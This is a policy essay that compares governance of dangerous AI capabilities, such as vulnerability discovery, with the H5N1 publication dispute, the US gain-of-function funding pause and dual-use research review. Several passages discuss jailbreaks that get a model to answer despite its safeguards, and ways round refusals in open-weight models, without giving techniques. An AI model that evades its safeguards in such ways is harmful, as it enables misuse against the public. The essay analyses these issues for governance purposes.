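# Governing AI capabilities that are dangerous because they work: lessons from H5N1 publication, the gain-of-function pause and P3CO review

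## How a dangerous capability differs from a flaw

In AI governance, a dangerous capability is something an AI system does well that could cause serious harm if someone misused it. Examples include finding weaknesses in software and helping with work on pathogens. A bank can use the first to check its own software, and a vaccine developer can use the second for virology research. The usual response to a dangerous product is to find the defect and fix it, but neither of these abilities is a malfunction, so there is no obvious defect to fix.

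Governments faced this difficulty in the life sciences before they faced it in AI. In 2011 scientists and US officials began to argue over whether journals should publish two studies of how the bird flu virus H5N1 could spread between mammals. The experiments alarmed people because they had succeeded. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of proposals before funding. AI companies and officials faced comparable decisions in 2025 and 2026. How much they can learn from the earlier cases depends on how a dangerous capability differs from a flaw, because most established practice in computer security deals with flaws.

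### Defects, vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

A defect is a departure from intended behaviour that the maker can in principle correct without losing the intended function. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, the maker corrects the arithmetic and the program still pays people. A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker can use. Security agencies define the term a little more broadly. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, defines a vulnerability as "a weakness in software, hardware, or configuration that can be exploited". This includes a carelessly configured server as well as badly written code, and both can be corrected.

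Someone who finds a vulnerability in a product can warn users by publishing it, but that also alerts attackers. If the finder tells no one, users remain exposed to the next person who discovers it. The security profession's compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases.

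1. Discovery: a researcher finds the vulnerability.
2. Reporting: the researcher sends a report to the maker, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the maker checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue.
4. Remediation: the maker develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch, and the researcher confirms that it works.
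5. Public awareness: the parties publish the vulnerability together with the remedy.
6. Deployment: the people who run the software install the fix.

CISA advises makers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to look for other mistakes of the same class while repairing the reported one. The vulnerability then gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, and an advisory tells customers how severe the problem is and what to do about it. CISA warns makers against the "silent fix", a repair not mentioned in the release notes, because customers are far less likely to install it.

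The secrecy in this process is temporary and is meant only to let the maker finish the remedy before attackers hear of the flaw. CISA is wary of even that much secrecy. Long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may discover the same flaw on their own, and an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. The whole process therefore depends on the fourth phase. Without a fix, the maker has no use for the head start, and the advisory warns of a flaw without telling readers what to do about it.

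### One flaw, and a model that finds flaws

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular file-sharing program that would let an outsider read private files. She reports it to the maker, who confirms the flaw, writes a patch, sends it to her to check, and releases it with an advisory. Publication temporarily increases the risk to customers who are slow to install the patch, because attackers can now read about the flaw. But each installation reduces the danger, and once every copy is patched, knowledge of the flaw is useless to an attacker. The program still shares files, and customers have lost nothing they wanted.

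Suppose a researcher discovers instead that a new AI model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found decades-old vulnerabilities that automated tests and human experts had missed, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. The researcher can report this capability to the developer, who can confirm it by testing, but the developer has no error to correct because the model is doing what a good programming model should do. Patching any one flaw the model finds leaves it able to find others, including flaws in programs that nobody has written yet. The researcher also has no natural time to publish, because there is no fix to wait for.

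Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* says of this difficulty that "the same capability runs in both directions". The general term is dual use, which means that the same thing can be used for benefit or harm. (Export-control law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military applications.) The hole in the file-sharing program was not dual use in any meaningful sense, since no customer needed it. But a maintainer who wants to repair a program and an intruder who wants to break into it make the same request of the model, and their actions differ only after it answers.

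The line between defects and capabilities is not perfectly clear. A company that trains a model to write code may also get a model that is good at breaking code. Someone could fairly call that a departure from what the company intended, but it does not meet the other half of the definition of a defect, because correcting it would probably impair the intended function. A model that could no longer recognise a dangerous error in a program would also be worse at writing programs without such errors.

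### Three things people mean by a fix

People do nevertheless talk of fixing a dangerous model, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean removing the ability from the model itself. Developers have tried to do this by filtering the training data or by training the model to lose what it has learned. Where removal succeeds, that model no longer poses the danger, no matter who holds a copy. Removal usually takes away some of the benefit too, for the reason just given.

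More often they mean repairing the safeguards. Safeguards are measures around a model that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring of what users do, vetting of who the users are, and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block risky requests or answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Jailbreaks are defects because the company meant the model to refuse and it did not, and the company can try to correct that while leaving legitimate uses alone. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits them fairly well, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* proposes borrowing its norms, arguing that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. But fixing a jailbreak repairs only the safeguard. The model's dangerous ability is as strong as before, and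 the next jailbreak may give full access to it.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses "AI model" for the trained program at the core of an application and "AI system" for the whole application, including its interface and content filters. It notes that a filter against questions about bioweapons may count as part of the system or as an outside control on it, depending on where one draws the boundary. That choice makes little practical difference for a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers, but a great deal for a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the numerical parameters produced by training and cannot recall them. The download does not include the developer's filters and monitoring. If someone finds a way round the refusals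 in a downloaded model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

The remaining sense of "fix" is protecting whatever the capability could harm. This means patching software when a model can find flaws in it, and measures such as detecting outbreaks early and having vaccines and treatments ready when a model helps with biology. Song and colleagues call this kind of work societal resilience and treat it as a line of research separate from building and testing models. The dangerous capability can itself help with this work, as when maintainers run the model on their own code before attackers do.

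Protecting targets and repairing safeguards both leave the capability intact, and only removal eliminates it. A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem with a dangerous model is therefore not very informative unless the company says which of these it did.

### What a response costs the defenders

Protection is easy in some fields and nearly impossible in others. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) built a framework for publication decisions around that difference in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether a given piece of published research would be more useful to attackers or to defenders. Publication gives attackers little if people outside the scientific community are about to discover the same thing independently. Its usefulness to defenders depends on whether an adequate solution exists and how hard it is to spread that solution to everyone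 who needs it.

Defenders who learn of a software flaw can do a lot with that knowledge quickly. A small team can often write a patch and distribute it online to millions of machines at almost no cost per machine. This is a large part of why disclosure often favours defence in computer security.

Disclosure works for most software flaws because they are cheap to patch, but some flaws are not. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of master-keyed locks, where one key opens every door in a building. If the design of these locks has a weakness, owners have to replace the hardware door by door. Many will not pay for that, so publishing the weakness may help burglars more than owners. Most dangerous capabilities also lack a cheap remedy, so a flaw that is too expensive to fix raises many of the same problems as a capability.

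Shevlane and Dafoe complained that the AI debate had imported concepts and conclusions from computer security without checking whether the downsides were similar, which they doubted. In an appendix, they distinguish a deficiency in a technology from the malicious use of a technology that works. The second is harder to patch. For example, an impostor using a model that writes convincing messages in another person's style exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Institutions can adapt, such as by confirming payments over a second channel, but only slowly and each at its own expense. Shevlane and Dafoe advised AI researchers to draw on a broader set of neighbouring fields.

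A model that finds software flaws fits their framework awkwardly, because the ability is not itself a defect but the programs it threatens can be patched. Each flaw still takes little effort to fix. The worry is that a model may report flaws faster than maintainers can repair them or customers can install the repairs.

A warning is much harder to act on in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines take time to develop and manufacture, and people must then agree to take them. It would also reach fewer of the people who need it. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and security, observes that structures for sharing information about cyber threats are comparatively developed, whereas government and industry have no pre-established mechanism for sharing information about biological risks.

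### Whether the danger belongs to the model

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call a property of a model dangerous. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged a closely related assumption in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it.

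Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to lure people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of such an email is unremarkable, typically mentioning an urgent deadline and asking the reader to click on something, so no jailbreak is needed to get a model to write it. The harmful content is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer who wanted to guarantee that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern synthetic biology in general and also need no jailbreak, so a guarantee against helping one would require the model to refuse all bioengineering requests.

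They conclude that defences belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers put its output to use. Email scanners and lists of malicious links already do this for phishing. They also notice something about incentives that bears directly on the difference between defects and capabilities. A developer that catches its model producing "dangerous" text can correct the behaviour and avoid bad press. A developer that finds its model can carry out a whole hacking operation has no such remedy, and must admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. It would do better not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the testing. (Their account leaves out the option of not releasing the model.)

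Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted some of this. They accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also accept that closed models may have a safety advantage, because the company can review an account's hundreds of past queries, which is far easier than judging each query as it arrives.

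I think there is a better reply available, though it concedes a good deal.

Safety and capability are different properties. Whether a model causes harm depends on who uses it and against what, but its ability to find flaws in a large program does not, and testers can measure that ability before anyone deploys the model. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such measurement, since they want testing to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their argument is a strong reason not to certify a model as safe, but it doesn't rule out saying that a model has an ability others should prepare for.

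Their essay's estimate of the size of the effect has held up less well. They judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That judgement was about the models of the time and does not apply to models that find flaws experts had missed for decades.

### From a capability to a release decision

AI as Normal Technology uses "marginal risk" to mean something close to what others call uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a tool or publication over what was already available. Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor credit an OpenAI study of biological threats with comparing people who had a language model against people who had the internet, which earlier studies had failed to do. But they object that a few hours of looking for information reveals little about whether someone could obtain a laboratory, reagents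 and equipment. A study can accurately measure uplift on one step without testing the step that stops most people.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger precautions. Song and colleagues note that developers and regulators often define thresholds through measurable indicators such as test results, and give the example of a system that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. In a capability-gated release, the developer considers both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, so crossing a threshold does not by itself determine how the model is released. A developer might release a very capable model to the public with strong safeguards, but might withhold the weights of a less capable one.

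Trusted access is an option between public release and no release, in which the developer gives a capability to vetted users but withholds it from the public. For a model that finds software flaws, the obvious candidates are those who maintain important software. They get time to find and repair weaknesses before others have a comparable tool, much as coordinated disclosure gives a maker time to repair a reported flaw. Aspen Digital argues that releases should be paced to what defenders can absorb, and that the access rules, starting with who is eligible, should be public, as vulnerability disclosure policies are.

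Trusted access only partly resembles coordinated disclosure, which removes the software flaw if the embargo ends well. A successful period of trusted access leaves fewer weaknesses to find, but the model remains just as good at finding them. The developer also does not fully control when the period ends. CISA cautions that someone else may discover the same flaw during an embargo, and similarly, a rival may train an equally capable model and publish its weights.

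## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 transmission studies, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 rarely infects people but kills a large share of those known to have caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus had never spread steadily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could adapt to spread between mammals.

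In 2011 two groups studying H5N1 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier's group was at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Neither group showed that its virus would spread between people, or how likely such a virus was to arise in nature.

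No patch could correct what a virus might become, so the argument turned on who should be allowed to read the details.

### The advice to withhold

Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news". The press played up these remarks. His group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper to *Nature*. The papers soon reached the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research others could misuse.

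The board had no legal power over either journal and little experience of advising against publication. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) notes that in 2005 the board reviewed work reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and quickly supported publication. For the H5N1 papers, it unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) says the government passed this on to authors and editors as non-binding advice.

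Board members defended the decision in *Science* six weeks later, in an article that appears with the other official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They granted that the central finding was valuable, since governments could now prepare for a virus that might arise naturally, but thought readers could have this warning without the instructions.

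On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. The board had discussed a moratorium on communicating such results, but the scientists paused the experiments and continued to defend publication.

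### The reversal

The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. The group reached a consensus that redaction was not viable for these two papers. It preferred to see them published in full after a biosafety review and a campaign to explain the work to the public. It also wanted the moratorium to continue.

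Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the studies, attended the WHO meeting but did not support full publication, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease policy centre at the University of Minnesota. The group was also open to criticism because its members included Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and several other influenza specialists. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that how much safety is enough is a question of values for society to decide, not experts with "a horse in the race". WHO had told participants to leave the wider social questions aside and find practical solutions, so their conclusion is better evidence on whether redaction would work than on whether the research was worth its risks.

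The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Both groups had revised their papers, and the board saw unpublished epidemiological data and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The two sides of the split vote interpreted the same manuscript differently. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority saw no virus in either paper that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health, and would cooperate less on influenza. The minority thought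 that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the parent strain, and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term.

It's hard to say how much of the reversal came from the new facts. The board had asked whether a secure system yet existed for giving the details only to people who needed them, and officials said no, so a member who still favoured partial publication in principle had no workable version to vote for. But the clarifications clearly mattered too. The majority insisted that the paper leave out any further information that would enable someone to build a virus with both dangerous properties, and said such information would need separate consideration.

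NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the US health secretary accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The research pause outlasted the dispute over the papers. The organisers extended the pause well beyond the original 60 days, until three leading researchers argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In January 2013, a year after the pause began, the original signatories and one new signatory declared it over.

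### Why partial publication failed

The board's original advice depended on sharing the full studies with surveillance laboratories and qualified researchers, while the public would get only the conclusions. The US government said in December 2011 that it was working on a secure way to do this. The journals' editors would consider leaving data out only if there was a way to share the full results with influenza researchers who needed them.

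No system existed for sharing the removed details only with approved recipients, and the WHO meeting found that nobody could build one quickly. Someone would have to decide who qualified and which organisation would run the scheme. The details would then have to reach laboratories in many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating in birds. If enough laboratories received them to be useful for surveillance, the details would be very difficult to keep confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new.

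Withholding details for safety could also have made it harder to share them with the people meant to receive them. US export rules generally exempt research results that scientists intend to publish openly. Scientists who agree to hold results back may lose the exemption, and may then need a licence to send the details to a colleague abroad. The US government warned in a footnote to its dual-use policy of March 2012 that restricting publication may have implications under export-control law.

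Freedom-of-information law was another obstacle to sharing the details only with approved researchers. If a US agency held the details unclassified, they would be federal records that anyone could request, and the agency would need a legal exemption to refuse. Classifying the research would have avoided this, but then most of the foreign laboratories that needed it could not have received it.

Restricting the papers also created a diplomatic problem. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had adopted an agreement under which countries share influenza samples and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Countries that supplied H5N1 samples would have been unhappy that the US government was deciding which of their scientists could read the results.

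Partial publication still had serious defenders, including the ethicist David Resnik, who thought it a reasonable compromise between advancing science and preventing harm. The difficulties in 2012 mostly concerned time and law, so they do not refute this view. The WHO group said the world might need a system of controlled access in future, and the NSABB, including its dissenting members, urged the US government to develop one. Eight months after the board's reversal, there was still no such system. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes decisions about distribution as "binary", a choice between open publication and a severe restriction such as classification.

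### Withholding until a treatment works

The draft report also said that where countermeasures were lacking, it might be appropriate to delay publishing a finding until they had been developed, tested and made widely available.

Scientists did something close to this the following year. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, from the bacterium that causes botulism. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so the researchers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone could show that a treatment worked. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence became public.

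This resembles coordinated disclosure much more closely than the H5N1 case does. The embargo had a clear end point that a laboratory could test for, and the remedy was a product that already existed. The equivalent for H5N1 would have been enough effective vaccine and antiviral drugs for a pandemic, and the board judged the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread emergency. An embargo on those terms might have lasted for decades. It would also have done more harm, since the case for releasing the H5N1 details was that surveillance laboratories could use them immediately.

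### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to publish in *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules require a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU. The list includes highly pathogenic H5 viruses, and the rules treat technical information as technology. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as the only instrument available to them, according to slides on the case posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

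Enemark (2017) explains in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that nobody in Europe had applied these export rules to a scientific manuscript before. Deliberately exporting without a licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement.

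The rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It held that his study went beyond known methods, citing *Science*'s willingness to publish it as evidence of novelty. It also held that producing an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. Because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons, the court read the exemptions narrowly. The ruling meant similar Dutch studies would also need permits, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

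The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in the summer of 2015 (accounts of the date range from 18 June to 15 July). It held that the Haarlem court should not have decided the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no damage and had no remaining legal interest. It did not find that the Haarlem court had misread the export rules.

There is therefore no standing judgment on whether the H5N1 work was basic research, or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence for the paper. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, wrote in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that, as far as he knew, the courts had also not addressed publication in a journal inside the EU, which foreign readers could download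 within minutes. He said the common view was that scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. The government similarly told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling left the export-control system in place.

Enemark thinks the government should have had an option between refusing a licence and allowing full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which a researcher could send the complete findings to a list of named scientists. This would at least have addressed the editors' complaint about colleagues with a real need for the findings. But his scheme would also send the findings to diplomatic representatives of every state in the Biological Weapons Convention. That might reassure governments that suspect each other of secret weapons work, but it is hard to see how the details would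 stay confidential with so many recipients.

### What each side could show

Fouchier's main argument for publication was that field teams who knew which changes to look for could find a dangerous strain early and try to eradicate it. If that failed, he said, scientists would have gained months to test vaccines and drugs. The NSABB majority and the WHO group accepted versions of this argument.

Keim doubted that the world could act on such a warning, because he was "not confident at all" that surveillance would spot an emerging virus in time and thought the vaccines and drugs would be inadequate even if it did. The board's minority added that natural viruses might not evolve as the laboratory viruses had, in which case a list of laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. Supporters of publication could show that the information was relevant to surveillance, but not that surveillance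 in 2012 was fast enough to use it.

The editors stressed scientific checking and access. Philip Campbell of *Nature* called it essential for public health that influenza researchers have the full details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* worried that scientists already working with related strains might need the details to protect the public. These are good reasons to give influenza researchers the details, but they became reasons to give them to everyone only because there was no way to reach those researchers alone, as Alberts more or less said when he explained his journal's default of publishing in full.

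Fouchier and two colleagues also argued that withholding the details would achieve little, because methods for creating similar viruses were already in print. Their strongest evidence was that two groups using different experiments had reached the same general conclusion at about the same time. Enemark replies that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, so a reader needs less time and skill. That seems right. Also, if the details added nothing to what was already available, they could not have added much to surveillance either. Fouchier's side needed the paper to be new enough to help public health but not new enough to help an attacker. This is possible to some degree, since a surveillance laboratory and an attacker lack different things, but nobody demonstrated it.

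The case against publication rested mainly on the risk of misuse. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed CIDRAP, did not want to give "bad guys a road map". David Franz, another member, worried about amateurs as well as terrorists. However, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons proliferation found that the use of acquired knowledge depends heavily on organisation and management, which a written method does not provide. Nobody could credibly quantify the risk. Enemark notes that past experience is a poor guide because an intelligent adversary adapts to countermeasures. The security briefing that the board heard in March was also secret.

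Experts also disagreed about how severe the threat was. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the official fatality rate was too high because it counted mainly hospital patients and missed people with mild infections. Osterholm and a colleague, Kelley, answered that the available antibody studies supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. The danger from the modified viruses was even less certain, because virologists disagreed about whether they would behave in humans as they did in ferrets. Enemark observes that a lower estimate did not clearly favour publication, because there was less to gain from preparing for a virus that was less dangerous than people had feared.

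*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the risk that other laboratories would repeat the work unsafely as a secondary concern for the board in 2011. Concern about accidents later grew. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that the chance of an accidental infection among laboratory workers approaches 20 per cent over ten years. Fouchier answered that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. Both claims can be true, because an infected worker does not necessarily start a pandemic, and the disagreement is about how often such an infection would lead to one. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both sat on the board, wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate as a whole had by then largely moved from misuse to safety.

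Publication was also irreversible, and this was the best argument for caution. The board could change its mind in March 2012 only because it had earlier advised withholding. Had the journals printed everything in December, a later vote for redaction would have been pointless, much as a developer cannot recall a model's open weights. Imperiale argued that under such uncertainty the burden should fall on those who want to publish. Enemark thinks this too cautious, because a pandemic eventually ends and governments can mitigate its effects. That is a weak objection, since the deaths would be permanent. But irreversibility supports delay better than it supports permanent secrecy. Waiting could also do harm if a natural strain was on its way, which is why the WHO group spoke of urgency.

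### What became of the promised benefits

Under the board's first plan, everyone would still have learned that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which was reason enough to fund vaccines and watch the virus closely. The case for publishing the full details therefore rests only on benefits that required knowing the specific mutations.

The later evidence on that test is thin. Fouchier described field teams recognising a dangerous strain from the published changes and eradicating it in time, but this has not yet been demonstrated in any outbreak. The details may still have improved many routine judgements about which strains deserve attention, though such improvements would be hard to trace to two papers.

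The outbreak of H5N1 in cattle has revived the argument. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 review, argues that scientists cannot understand pandemic risk by studying only the viruses now in circulation, because pandemics come from viruses that have evolved. It says that cautious oversight and public hostility now deter researchers from examining what a strain could become. The review makes a reasoned, expert case for such experiments, but it discusses research that has not been done more than results from the work published in 2012.

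No known attack or outbreak is traceable to the papers either. That is also weak evidence, because the board feared a rare catastrophe, and some years without one would be likely even if its concern was justified.

### The March 2012 policy on dual-use research

There was wide agreement that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his result at a conference, and the authors' careers depended on publication. The board said that reviewers should identify the potential for misuse early in the research. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues in the Netherlands wanted scientists to consider it from the funding stage onwards, with advice from a permanent commission. The Dutch government rejected the commission in 2014.

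The White House issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The term means life-science research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to, for example, public health or national security. The policy required federal agencies to screen the unclassified research they conducted or funded.

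1. Check whether the project involves any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu.
2. Check whether it could reasonably produce any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective.
3. If both apply, decide whether the project meets the full definition of dual-use research of concern.
4. If it does, weigh the risks and benefits, and agree a plan with the researchers to reduce the risks.

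The plan might change the design of an experiment, add safety measures or settle in advance how to communicate the results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or withdraw funding. The policy kept redaction as an option six weeks after the WHO meeting had found it unworkable for the H5N1 papers, and did not create the missing system for sharing redacted details.

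Epstein judges that the policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage, but calls it broader and shallower than the problem that prompted the debate. It covered many agents and effects unrelated to pandemic influenza, yet it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than much less risky research. It also did not apply to privately funded work.

The policy also did not settle which research deserved the extra scrutiny. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2015 that the concept of dual use had failed to identify such research clearly. By then, officials were more immediately worried about accidents at government laboratories than about publication, and in October 2014 the White House paused funding for some of the experiments themselves.

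## The US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017

In June 2014 a mistake at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax. On 1 July workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, and news soon broke that CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. CDC's director told a press conference that the incidents raised "serious and troubling questions", according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

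None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, as NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) makes clear. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is harmless. The disputed part makes pathogens more dangerous, as the H5N1 experiments did. The incidents were still relevant because the case for those experiments assumed that good laboratories could contain the viruses, and some of the country's most respected laboratories had mishandled anthrax and lost track of smallpox. A similar mistake with a virus that spread easily between people could be far worse.

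That July Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist who had worked with Galvani to estimate the chance of laboratory infections, helped organise a meeting of about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to call for a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments. Others thought such a call was too hostile to experimental science, and wanted a rigorous analysis of risks and benefits before future work went ahead. The group named itself the Cambridge Working Group and issued a statement that stressed the analysis, which hundreds of scientists signed.

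Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, responded with a website called Scientists for Science. Hundreds of people signed its statement, which expressed confidence in existing biosafety standards and called for open debate. Racaniello objected that nobody can predict which research will produce the next good result. That is a fair warning against precise forecasts of benefit, but funding agencies already choose between proposals without knowing what they will yield.

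### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. It covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Agencies would release no new money for projects that they could reasonably expect to make any of these viruses more pathogenic in mammals, or more transmissible between mammals by the respiratory route. Researchers could still study naturally occurring viruses, unless their tests were likely to produce the same changes.

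In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the pause applied to every influenza virus, including mild ones, but not to computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Agencies stopped the relevant work under existing contracts, but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop. The government also asked researchers with no federal funding to stop.

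In practice, many grant holders had less choice about pausing than the request implied. Some described the letters they received from NIH as "cease-and-desist" letters, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) states that the pause also covered continuation funding. A scientist who carried on could therefore spend the rest of the current award but not count on the next instalment.

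The announcement also set out how the pause would end. NSABB would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference on them, and the government would then adopt a policy and lift the pause. The government allowed six months for the first two steps and three for the policy, and aimed to finish in less than a year. A written condition for ending a halt is useful in any field, and it is worth checking whether the June 2026 suspension of two AI models included one.

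### The projects and the exemptions

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. In *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Shea (2014) compared this with the 1,008 grants that the main funder, NIH's infectious-disease institute, had issued in fiscal year 2013. He concluded that the effect was probably concentrated in a narrow field. He also noted that federal funding moratoria were uncommon. Since 2001 the government had mostly responded to concerns about the misuse of biology by issuing guidance and leaving institutions to review their own projects.

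The count of 18 was provisional because NIH was still discussing the details of experiments with the scientists. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins put the total at 21 projects, 10 of which had later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the 10 concerned influenza and five concerned MERS (TheBlaze, 2017).

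Research was exempt from the pause only if the head of the funding agency determined in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Scientists applied through the official who managed their grant or contract, and agency staff forwarded the cases they thought might qualify.

Research on MERS shows why the government needed exemptions. Scientists had discovered the disease only in 2012, and they wanted a small animal for studying it and testing treatments. Ordinary mice do not catch the virus easily, so one approach was to adapt the virus to mice. Adapting it makes it more pathogenic in a mammal, and that brought the work under the pause whether or not the adapted virus was more dangerous to people. Wolinetz (2024), who had headed science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that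 early studies to develop such animal models were among those exempted. The exemption for mouse studies came about two months into the pause.

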